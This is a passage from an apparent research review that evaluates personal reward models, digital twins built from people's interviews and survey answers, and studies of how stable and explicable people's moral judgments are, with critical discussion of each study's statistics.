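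SolAr also produces a description of each person. For example, it estimates that when respect for boundaries conflicted with social expectations, one commenter put boundaries first 90 percent of the time and another only 45 percent. Lee and Goldwasser suggest that the best test of these figures would be to ask the commenters whether they recognise themselves in them, which nobody has done. They also tried describing the comments with Schwartz's ten basic values, but this scored 75.8, lower than using comments on similar situations directly. They suspect that the ten values are too abstract for everyday disputes.

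### Choosing who gets a kidney

The kidney study that Freedman described fitted one set of weights to everyone. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) compared such a group model with a separate model for each person. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, about 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients in the first dataset differed in features such as drinking, dependants and criminal record, and those in the second differed in features such as obesity, working hours and time on the waiting list.

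Sheraz and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 30 participants in the first dataset and 80 in the second, using 80 percent of the person's choices for training and the rest for testing. They repeated this with three standard learning algorithms. The individual models did better than the group model in five of the six comparisons, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. In the sixth, the group model scored 90.9 percent and the individual models 89.9. The paper's conclusion that individual models consistently did better overstates this result.

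Participants may have had quite different priorities despite the small gap. The features listed for both datasets include the participant's age, politics, religion and city, as well as the patients' characteristics. If the group model used these, it could tell many of the 30 participants apart and learn different priorities for them, which would make it partly a personal model. The group model also learned from everyone's choices, while each individual model had only a few hundred. To measure what personal information adds, researchers would need a group model that uses only the patients' characteristics, and Sheraz and colleagues report no such model.

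### Individual readers of moral language

People can also disagree about which moral concerns a text expresses. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each concern, an annotator could mark the tweet as expressing the virtue (such as care), the corresponding vice (such as harm), or neither. Each annotator labelled about 5,600 tweets on average, far more than most personal models are trained on.

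The researchers compared three versions of the language model BERT. The standard version predicts the same label for every annotator. The second adds three numbers for each annotator, which make each of the three labels more or less likely whatever the tweet says. The third gives each annotator a full set of weights on 256 features of the text, so two annotators can respond differently to the same words.

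Macro F1 averaged 62.6 across the five concerns for the standard version, 66.8 for the second and 72.8 for the third. Scores rose most for purity (56.3 to 72.9) and authority (57.3 to 71.3), where annotators agreed least. The score for fairness rose only from 69.7 to 74.9.

The second version's improvement may come entirely from labelling habits. When Ren and colleagues replaced its learned numbers with a count of how often each annotator used each label, it did about as well. A model can better predict someone who rarely marks any tweet as moral once it has learned that habit, but we can't infer what the person values from the habit alone. The third version's further six-point gain is more interesting because it depends on how an annotator responds to particular content.

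Even these six points may not reflect moral priorities. The annotators were deciding what a tweet expressed, and they could label it as loyal without admiring loyalty. An annotator might label more tweets as being about purity because they care about it and so notice it more often, or because they understood the instructions differently. The annotators' answers to a questionnaire about their own moral values could help separate these explanations, but Ren and colleagues did not have access to them.

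Averaging the predictions for all 23 annotators to produce one label per tweet did substantially worse at predicting pooled labels than a standard model trained on them. Because the annotators had mostly labelled different sets of tweets, many of the 23 predictions were for tweets unlike any that annotator had read. A model that fits each person well on familiar material can therefore be a poor basis for a group decision.

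### Reward models with a part for each user

Developers who want a chatbot to suit individual users usually can't collect thousands of judgments from each one. Many therefore use a reward model that is mostly shared, with a small part for each user. The score that user u gives to answer y to question x is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x, y) is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the answer. The matrix V, shared by all users, turns that list into a few scores, and w_u is the user's own weights on those scores. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as in an ordinary reward model, but keeps track of who made each comparison.

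For example, suppose there are two shared scores. Answer A gets 2 on the first and 0 on the second, while answer B gets 0.5 and 1.5. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A totals 1.6 and B totals 0.7, so the model predicts that the user will choose A 71 percent of the time. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A totals 0.4 and B totals 1.3, and the prediction falls to 29 percent. For a new user, the developer can leave V unchanged and learn two weights from that user's first few comparisons.

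These weights can't be read as a value ranking, because the shared scores have no fixed meaning. If we replaced the two scores with their sum and their difference, the first user's weights would change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.3, but every prediction would stay the same. This is another failure of identifiability, since even unlimited comparisons could not show which pair of scores is the right one. Some methods restrict the weights, for example by requiring them to be positive and add up to 1. This rules out some alternative pairs of scores but doesn't give the remaining ones a moral meaning.

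In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested whether accounting for each user's differences from the shared model improves predictions. They represented each user's weights as a shared set plus a personal deviation, fitted the whole model, and then set every deviation to zero. If accuracy drops, the deviations contain useful information about individuals.

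The tests used two datasets of real people's comparisons of chatbot answers. PRISM covers value-laden conversations with people from 75 countries, and Community Alignment covers people in five countries. On Community Alignment, with 200 users and typically 225 comparisons each, an existing reward model predicted 64.0 percent of held-out choices. The new model predicted about 67.0 percent. Removing all the personal deviations changed this by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the improvement came from fitting the model's shared part to this population. PRISM gave the same result, with much less data for each user.

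For 60 new users, the researchers kept the shared part of the model fixed and learned only each user's deviation from it, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. This never did better than treating the new user as average. With five comparisons it did 1.2 points worse, because the model fitted chance variation as if it were personal taste.

The method can find personal differences when they are strong enough. On data from 60 simulated users with different tastes, a model fitted to each user got 91 percent right, against 52 percent for one shared model. The method also recovered the preferences of two groups of users after the researchers altered the PRISM data to make those preferences opposite. Real users' differences may be weaker, or the language model's representation of answers may not capture them, so Eldagla and colleagues say only that their method could not recover individual preferences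 from the real users' data. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even users with at least 200 comparisons showed no benefit from individual models.

Eldagla and colleagues also explain why an earlier method, LoRe, had reported much better results. LoRe's published code stored each preferred answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. Once they corrected the format, LoRe's accuracy on held-out choices fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the existing reward model.

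Personal models clearly helped for the moral annotators but not in these tests, and one likely reason is the kind of data. Each annotator answered the same direct question thousands of times, whereas a choice between two chatbot answers depends on accuracy, length, tone and much else. A few hundred such choices may reveal very little about any one of a person's values.

### Helpful answers for a particular user

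*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a specific user needs from an answer. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and accompanied by that user's criteria for a good answer, usually about five. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them, and a reward model has to pick the one written to meet them. The benchmark tests helpfulness and relevance, not moral judgment.

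Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in any of the three areas, with 75.94 percent right, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. All three companies have since released stronger models. Ma and colleagues take the results as a sign that reward models struggle with personalization. But the models had no information about the user in the main test, so the 76 percent shows how often general good sense is enough to get the answer right. One user, for example, wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which many people would consider part of a good answer anyway.

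The pairs also differ in ways unrelated to the user. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, but they rated the preferred ones higher. On questions about society, the preferred answers averaged 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. Classifiers that used only function words or simple measures of style could tell the two kinds apart up to 65 percent of the time. That is well above chance, although Ma and colleagues consider it low enough to rule out a stylistic shortcut.

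General reward models became less accurate when given ten items from the user's history, while Gemini 3 Flash was right 98 to 99 percent of the time when given the user's actual criteria. It probably helped that Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers from those criteria, but the large difference still suggests that models can apply a person's standards well once they have them, and that inferring those standards from the person's past is harder. Ma and colleagues partly solved this problem by training a separate model to infer likely criteria from a user's history. Its output made up for the accuracy lost with raw histories, and often raised scores above those achieved without personal information.

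They also tested five kinds of reward model designed for personalization. The versions built on Llama 3.1 8B scored between 49 and 68 percent without a profile, mostly below the best general models. Adding profiles improved 12 of 15 results, by up to 7.4 points. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, profiles helped some methods and harmed others. The researchers had to adapt the methods to users with a single question each, so this test may understate how well the methods could do with a longer record.

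### Users with unusual preferences

Gârbacea argues for personal models partly on the grounds that they serve people whom a model of the average serves badly. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) show in *PAFO* that a personal model can fail the same people. In their first dataset, each of 100 simulated users follows a mixture of ten existing reward models, usually dominated by one. The minority are the 15 users whose choices the others agree with least. In the second dataset, each of 500 simulated users prefers one of five writing styles. Sixty percent prefer an academic style, 25 percent a business style, and 5 percent each of the other three.

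The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Ten-model users: majority | Ten-model users: minority | Writing styles: majority | Writing styles: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, no personal part | 87.9 | 56.7 | 78.8 | 31.5 |
| VPL, which infers a hidden vector for each user | 86.7 | 50.3 | 77.2 | 30.9 |
| GPO, which learns from examples of each user's choices | 88.8 | 34.0 | 78.2 | 33.7 |
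| P-RLHF, which learns a vector for each user directly | 89.3 | 70.3 | 78.4 | 69.7 |
| PAFO | 91.1 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 74.5 |

On the first dataset, VPL and GPO predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than a standard model without personalization. GPO's accuracy of 34 percent is well below chance, so it must often have predicted the majority's preference for people who had the opposite one.

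Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to how personal models are trained, which is by reducing the average penalty over everyone's comparisons. Most comparisons come from people with common preferences, so the shared part of the model mainly learns to fit them. A user's own vector can only adjust what the shared part already represents, and a user with rare preferences has few similar users whose data could help.

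One remedy is to continue training the model on the minority's data alone. On the first dataset, this raised P-RLHF's minority score from 70.3 to 86.7 percent but lowered its majority score from 89.3 to 74.5 percent. A developer could keep both models, but would need to know which group each new user belonged to.

PAFO combines the two in a single model. The researchers first train a personal model on everyone, then train a separate copy further on each minority group. For every comparison in the training data, the model for that user's group gives a probability that the user prefers the first answer. A final model learns to match both these probabilities and the users' real choices. Developers need group labels only during training, because the final model works from the user's own vector and past choices.

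PAFO, which builds on P-RLHF, raised the minority's score by about 5 points over P-RLHF on each dataset without lowering the majority's. That is roughly 30 to 40 percent of what the specialists gained, and a 16-point gap remains on the first dataset. Giving minority users' data more weight in training also helped them, but it lowered the majority's score by 2 points on the writing-style data.

These users are all simulated, and their preferences are unusually clear-cut. Someone in the "literature" group always prefers the literary answer, even when the question is about job hunting. Real people's tastes are more mixed, and a rare moral view may be harder to recognise than a preference for literary answers. But the cause that Zhao and colleagues identify doesn't depend on style, so it could also affect models of moral judgment.

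Evidence from real people is less discouraging. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts the participants in PRISM into groups with similar preferences, some much larger than others. Its personal reward model predicted 65.3 percent of choices when every choice counted equally and 65.2 percent when every group did, so it predicted the choices of people in small groups about as well as those of people in large ones. But the method formed the groups itself, and someone with unusual views could end up in a large group of people they don't resemble. A direct test would check whether accuracy for each participant falls as their choices differ more from the majority's.

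## Matched experiments: people and their digital twins answering the same questions

In a matched experiment, a person and their digital twin (a language model imitating them) answer the same questions, and researchers compare the answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which builds twins from socio-economic survey data, calls every twin a "lossy representation" because no record captures everything about a person. The aim is for the twin's answers to be close enough to the person's to be useful.

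### Two encouraging results

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 US adults for two-hour voice interviews with an AI interviewer. The interviews covered participants' life stories, health, money, politics and religion, and ended with a question about what they valued most in life. Participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, and retook it two weeks later. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first version of the study, participants' digital twins matched their answers 85 percent as accurately as participants matched their own two weeks later.

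For a revision in late 2026, Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview and added a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly on the remaining 150 questions.

| What the model knows about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 64.9 | 69.3 |
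| The interview | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| The interview and the survey answers | 68.3 | 72.8 |

People repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time, while giving everyone the most common answer scored 59.3 percent. With Opus 5.5, the interview closed half of this gap, and the interview and survey answers together closed two thirds. Replacing the interview transcripts, which averaged about 6,500 words, with bullet-point summaries lowered the score only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent.

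Outsiders can't check the interview twins directly because the researchers have not released the transcripts. After collecting the data, three of the researchers founded a company that develops simulations of people.

Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset for the same purpose. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, finances and politics, in four surveys that took each person about two and a half hours in total. The held-out questions came from 16 well-known psychology and economics experiments and a study of what people would buy at different prices. Twins built with GPT-4.1-mini predicted the held-out answers with 71.7 percent accuracy. People matched their own earlier answers with 81.7 percent accuracy, so the twins were 88 percent as accurate as the people themselves.

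Ratios like these make the twins look better at predicting individuals than they are. Random guessing scored 59.2 percent on the same questions, or 72 percent of the benchmark, because near misses earned partial credit. In Park's study, predicting the most common answer for everyone reached 75 percent of the benchmark without using any information about the individual.

Some of the largest errors in Twin-2K-500 were on value-laden questions. When offered a hypothetical vaccine with a 5 percent risk of death against a flu with a 10 percent risk, about 45 percent of people refused it, but only 4 percent of their digital twins did. On another question, about 45 percent of people supported more deportations, while 74 percent of twins opposed them.

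### The mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested the same twins on questions written after the original surveys. The team, which included several of the people behind Twin-2K-500, ran 19 new studies with 1,784 members of the original panel, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy, misinformation and redistribution. They registered 164 outcomes in advance. For each person, they gave GPT-4.1 the answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then had it answer the new questions.

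To score accuracy, the researchers divided the distance between the person's answer and the twin's answer by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome.

| What the model knows about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
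|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, digital twins given a person's full record missed that person's answers by about 1.5 points on average, compared with about 1.6 for twins given no information about the person. The difference in error between twins given the full record and twins given demographic details is small enough to be chance. Twins given a summary a tenth as long as the full record did about as well as those given all of it.

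The twins were not a good model of the population either. Their average answer to a question was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. The researchers calculate that asking ten real people would give an error of about the same size.

### Accuracy and correlation

Accuracy measures how close each twin's answer is to its person's answer. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that also give higher answers than other twins.

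Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference between accuracy and correlation with two people of similar background who rate how much they feel a lack of control, from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other answers 4. Twins built from demographic details might both answer 3, each off by one point. Twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5, which is no more accurate but correctly shows who feels less in control and by how much. In the real data for this question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

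Researchers could easily correct the errors of the twins that answered 3 and 5. With real answers from a few participants, they could see that the twins answered one point too high and subtract one from the other twins' answers. No such correction would help with the twins that both answered 3, because their answers don't show which person feels less in control.

Most outcomes in the mega-study showed a much weaker relationship than this one. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers rank two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56 percent of the time. Predictions based on demographic details alone would be right about 55 percent of the time, and random guesses 50 percent. Correlations were higher for questions about personality, conflict and helping others, but lower for political questions and for those where one answer sounds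 more respectable. Describing someone's moral priorities would probably involve questions of both kinds.

Part of the problem may be that a record of 500 answers about personality and money contains only limited information about how someone will answer questions on other subjects. For each outcome, the researchers also trained a conventional prediction program on other participants' full records and their real answers to the same question. Even with answers from 650 people, the correlation between the program's predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as the program did when trained on 180 people, which is respectable for a method that was given no answers to the new question.

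### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the twins' errors. None of the 19 studies asked people to rank their moral values, so the effects on such a ranking described here are inferences.

The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's own (0.252). Some of the distance from the person's own answers is unavoidable, since people in the original Twin-2K-500 tests differed from their own earlier answers by about 0.18. But that inconsistency can't easily explain why the twins varied so little. If the model's default is to put fairness first, its description of a resident who puts loyalty first would probably make her look more like everyone else than she is, and a council reading many such descriptions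 would underestimate how much its residents disagree.

Where the twins did differ, they often followed stereotypes. Their answers were closer to those of twins built only from demographic details (0.132) than to the people's own answers. For example, liberals were more likely than conservatives to support regulation of fees and surcharges, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support. A resident whose priorities are unusual for her politics or religion might therefore get a description of her group instead of herself. The interview study suggests that a better record of the person can reduce this problem. With both the interview and survey answers, Opus 5.5's answers matched the person's on 73 percent of questions and a demographic prediction on 69 percent. With the interview alone, they matched the person's on 69 percent and the demographic prediction on 72 percent.

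The mega-study's twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A council that relied on twins would probably get its least reliable descriptions of poorer residents and those with strong convictions. Park and colleagues also found lower accuracy for people with little education or income, but these people's own answers changed more over two weeks, which may explain part of the gap. But in that study, moderates were among the hardest to predict from interviews. The scoring may explain the disagreement, because the mega-study gave partial credit for near misses, and a twin that answers near the middle is rarely far from a moderate's answer.

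The twins were more likely than people to believe that others are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They also accepted hiring algorithms more readily and found online targeting less intrusive. These questions come closest to moral priorities, so a description based on the twins' answers could overstate how much a person cares about others' welfare and understate how much they care about privacy. Someone comparing residents with each other might not notice, because the error would affect most of them in the same direction. These differences seem to depend on the model and the questions. On 92 survey questions related to ideology, Park and colleagues found almost no partisan slant in Opus 5.5's answers, even when the model had only demographic details.

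Finally, the twins were too knowledgeable and too rational. They showed near-perfect knowledge on factual questions that many people got wrong. In one study, people tended to stay with a green energy plan when it was the default, but the default had no such effect on the twins. The twins also followed published research where real people didn't. In a famous experiment on organ donation, they showed a strong default effect, while the people in this study showed none. GPT-4.1's training data probably included descriptions of that experiment.

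Deciding what counts as a mistake requires a normative assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued. If a model that leaves out someone's mistakes is used to find out what they value, that assumption comes from the language model, and no one chose it. The resulting account would probably also be too consistent. When Park and colleagues ran their interview twins twice, the twins repeated 96 percent of their survey answers, while the people themselves repeated 80 percent of theirs after two weeks.

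Some errors of this kind aren't "rational". In one of Park's games, participants could send money to a stranger, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. Sending everything would have earned the sender the most on average. People sent 68 percent, while the twins with the most detailed records sent 52 percent. Opus 5.5 sent 50 percent when it knew nothing about the person, so the twins may have stayed near the model's default.

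Park and colleagues also tested how people and their twins judge a harm when it seems deliberate. Apparent intent affected both groups' judgments, but the effect was about twice as large among the twins with the richest records (an effect size of 0.81, against 0.41 among people). This is only one experiment, but it suggests that twins could make people look more devoted to a moral principle than they are.

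### Why the studies disagree

Interviews and survey answers did equally well in Park's own comparison, at 69.4 and 69.3 percent, so interviews do not seem to explain why Park's results were better than those of the mega-study, which relied on questionnaires. How closely the record relates to the new questions probably matters more. Park's survey twins had read the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for another four in ten, even after the researchers had removed the overlapping questions. The mega-study's twins had to answer questions about luxury goods and hiring algorithms using records that seldom mentioned either.

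The studies also calculated correlation differently. The mega-study correlated people's answers with their twins' answers across people, one question at a time. For personality and the economic games, Park's headline figures are correlations across questions, calculated for one person at a time. This second method can give a model a high score for predicting what people are generally like. Suppose someone rates the importance of five values as 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2, and a model gives everybody 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The correlation across the five values is 0.96, although the model has learned nothing about this person. Calculated across people for any one value, the correlation would be undefined or zero, because the model gives everyone the same answer.

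Park's results depend heavily on whether the correlation is calculated within one person or across people. For personality traits, the interview twins' correlation was 0.83 across one person's traits but 0.56 across people. For the economic games, it was 0.48 across one person's games and 0.11 across people. The same problem could also affect tests of whether a twin can reproduce a person's value ranking. Most people may rank honesty above wealth, so a good match could come entirely from that shared order.

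Even when accuracy is measured across people, Park's twins did far better on the General Social Survey than the mega-study's twins did on new questions. For questions with ordered answers, the interview twins reached a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.76 for people's own answers two weeks apart. (These figures estimate the correlation between underlying views, so they are somewhat higher than ordinary correlations.) The choice of method therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and the familiarity of the subject probably explains much of the rest.

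The economic games give reason for caution about predicting moral behaviour from what people say about themselves. In one game, participants decided how much real money to share with a stranger. Their gifts correlated at only 0.13 with those of digital twins built from their interviews, while people's own gifts two weeks apart correlated at 0.45. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

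### Newer and specialised models

Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data. They also tried Centaur, a model trained on millions of choices from psychology experiments. None did better overall than the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which had a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, so these results may not hold for current ones.

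In a more recent comparison from the interview study, replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by about four percentage points for every kind of record, including demographic details. Using the interview instead of demographic details added 9.4 points with GPT-4o and 9.0 with Opus 5.5. The newer model was better at predicting how people answer in general, but apparently no better at using information about a particular person.

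Training on other people's answers helped more. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, on other participants' records and survey answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, within about four points of people's own consistency. The same training with only demographic details reached 62.2 percent, so the higher accuracy depended on the personal records. This method works only when researchers already have many people's answers to the questions they want to predict.

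### Replacing some human answers

Digital twins that are too inaccurate to describe one person could still reduce the number of interviews a council needs. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* They used a statistical method that combines real answers from some people with twins' answers for many others. The method estimates the twins' average error from the people who have both kinds of answer, then corrects for it. It reduces the number of human answers needed only if the twins can predict who will answer above or below the average. With unlimited twins, the largest possible reduction, as a share of human answers, is roughly the square of the correlation between twins' and people's answers across people.

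Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500, using the original GPT-4.1-mini twins. Each experiment gave different people different versions of a question, so they measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers among those who saw the same version. The median correlation was 0.028. At that level, a council that wants the precision of a 1,000-person survey would save less than one interview by using twins. The highest correlation was 0.26, which would save at most 67 interviews, too few to make up the shortfall if the survey reached only 900 people.

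Some of the same twins reproduced group results quite well. In one experiment, people became more willing to gamble when the researchers described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. The effect size was 0.76 among people and 0.94 among twins. But within each version, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.003, so the twins gave no useful information about how individuals differed.

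Many of these experiments had little obvious connection to the information in the twins' records. Wang and colleagues therefore added a more favourable test, a survey of what American Democrats and Republicans think of each other, to which a person's party is directly relevant. The average correlation was 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.222 for the newer GPT-5.4. It rose from 0.017 to 0.111 between two versions of Llama and fell slightly, from 0.195 to 0.187, between two versions of Qwen. The best possible saving was still only 6.9 percent.

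More personal detail did not reliably help either. The researchers used Twin-2K-500 participants to have models estimate how much each party exaggerates the other's hostility, then compared the results with the original survey. Replacing a short list of background facts with a written summary of the person reduced GPT-5.4's average error from 26.5 to 23.7 points, but raised Qwen3.8's from 20.5 to 29.2. These are errors in estimating differences between the parties, so they don't show whether either model described any individual better.

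## Experiments and interviews: how stable judgments are and whether stated reasons explain them

In Park's interview study, people changed about a fifth of their answers to a general survey within two weeks. To test whether moral judgments are steadier, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people to make the same life-and-death decisions up to ten times.

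### How often people change their answers

As in the kidney study by Sheraz and colleagues, participants chose between pairs of fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session. The researchers meant three of these to have an obvious answer and three to divide people. They varied the layout to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

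In one disputed pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one dependent and has waited seven years. B is also overweight, but could work longer hours after the transplant. Participants chose A 63 percent of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues measured *stability*, the share of a person's answers to the same pair that matched their most common answer. In the second study, average stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 percent for clear pairs and between 85.8 and 87.9 percent for disputed pairs. In the first study, only one of the three pairs meant to be disputed actually divided people, and its stability was 89.7 percent. The researchers put the overall rate of change on disputed pairs at around 10 to 18 percent.

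Participants varied widely around these averages. In the second study, only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs, while some scored 50 percent on a disputed pair, the lowest possible score. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59 percent on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a pair of options 86 percent of the time. A model that always predicts her usual answer is wrong the other 14 percent of the time, and no model can do better without information about when she will give the other answer. A model that repeats one of her earlier answers is right only about 76 percent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), when both answers are her usual one or both are the other one.

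That 76 percent is also her test-retest consistency, so a good model can predict her better than her own previous answer does. Researchers often report a digital twin's accuracy as a percentage of the person's consistency and treat 100 percent as the maximum, but a perfect model in this example would score 113 percent.

For a clear pair, the limit is about 99 percent, but almost any sensible model will reach it because nearly everyone gives the same answer. Randomly drawn pairs include both kinds, so their limit is probably between 86 and 99 percent. The individual kidney models that scored around 90 percent in the prediction tests may therefore have had little room to improve.

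### Noise or a change of mind

Someone may change her answer because she has no firm preference or because she has changed her mind. The stability score can't distinguish these cases. A person who picks A in the first five sessions and B in the last five scores 50 percent, and so does a person who switches back and forth. A model should follow the first person's recent answers, but should give A and B a 50 percent chance each when predicting the second person's next answer.

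Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the changes. Participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one disputed pair. In the second study they had to confirm every choice, and they went back and changed less than 2 percent of them.

Participants changed their answers more often when they saw the two patients as nearly equal. The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry weights to each participant's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' total scores. On disputed pairs, this gap correlated with stability at 0.43. Some of the correlation may be automatic, because the repeated pairs were among the answers used to fit the weights. But we would expect this pattern from a noisily rational person with fixed priorities. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a stability of 86 percent corresponds to a gap of about 1.8.

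Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may be indifferent between patients with similar scores, in which case her answers could change while her priorities stayed the same. Since the patients won't be indifferent, the researchers argue that a system that helps with these decisions needs to represent a person's indifference explicitly.

The researchers also tested whether people change how they decide between sessions. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4 percent. When the researchers replaced the participants' answers with those of a fixed rule, the session models agreed on 88.6 percent. They take the gap between 79.6 and 88.6 percent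 as evidence that people do change how they decide from one session to another.

Random errors in a person's choices could produce the same shortfall, because the fixed rule has no such errors. The small difference between same-person and different-person agreement is also misleading. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves were trained on only one session each and so had more random error. A better test for changes of mind would check whether models from neighbouring sessions agree more than models from sessions two weeks apart.

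The participants were mostly American and had nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might be more or less consistent. People also change their judgments in dilemmas that don't involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their judgment.

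Unstable answers are a particular problem because they come from close calls, which reveal the most about a person's priorities. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how errors on close calls affect reward models. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the 30 percent of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while swapping them in the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. A wavering person does less damage than these swaps, because most of her answers still match her usual view.

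### People who can't justify their judgment

A judgment can be stable even if the person is wrong about the reason for it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu recounts, people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position, and people explained their choice by nonexistent differences between the pairs.

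Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. Their experiment, in which participants chose among identical stockings, is good evidence that people can miss an influence on their choice and sincerely report another one. However, because the stockings were identical, participants had no good reason to give. A resident choosing between energy policies has real differences to consider, so her explanation is more likely to be right.

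The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgments usually come from a quick, automatic reaction and that people look for reasons afterwards. The best-known evidence is a study that Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy wrote up in 2000 but never published. Participants heard about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, keep it a secret and feel closer afterwards. Whenever a participant objected, the interviewer pointed out that nobody had been harmed.

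Only 20 percent of participants approved of the siblings' behaviour at the start, and 32 percent at the end. Many of the rest ran out of arguments but kept their view, saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt and colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*. If most moral judgments worked this way, a council reading a participant's written reasons would learn what she could think of afterwards, which might have little to do with why she chose a policy.

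Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that participants did have reasons but didn't believe the story. The researchers asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The students mostly accepted that the siblings would keep their secret (average rating 83), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

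Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt's team had. Twenty-one disapproved of the siblings' behaviour, and none of those who heard the interviewer's argument that it was harmless changed their verdict. On average, they selected 2.0 reasons from a list of five before the argument and 0.3 after it. Fifteen of the 21 also selected a statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong, so most of them looked dumbfounded. Yet when asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences.

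Seventeen students had given reasons that a lucky outcome doesn't answer, such as that the siblings could have harmed themselves or that incest is wrong whatever its results. After the interviewer's argument, 15 of them still withdrew at least one such reason. Royzman and colleagues suggest that participants in the original study stopped mentioning harm because the interviewer had ruled it out and they wanted to be cooperative. In a third study with stricter criteria, they estimated the rate of dumbfounding at close to zero.

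This reply is a convincing criticism of the original interviews, but it doesn't prove that beliefs about harm caused the students' disapproval. They may have disapproved first and then found it hard to believe that the siblings would be happy. The samples were also small, and the list may have suggested reasons that some students wouldn't have thought of.

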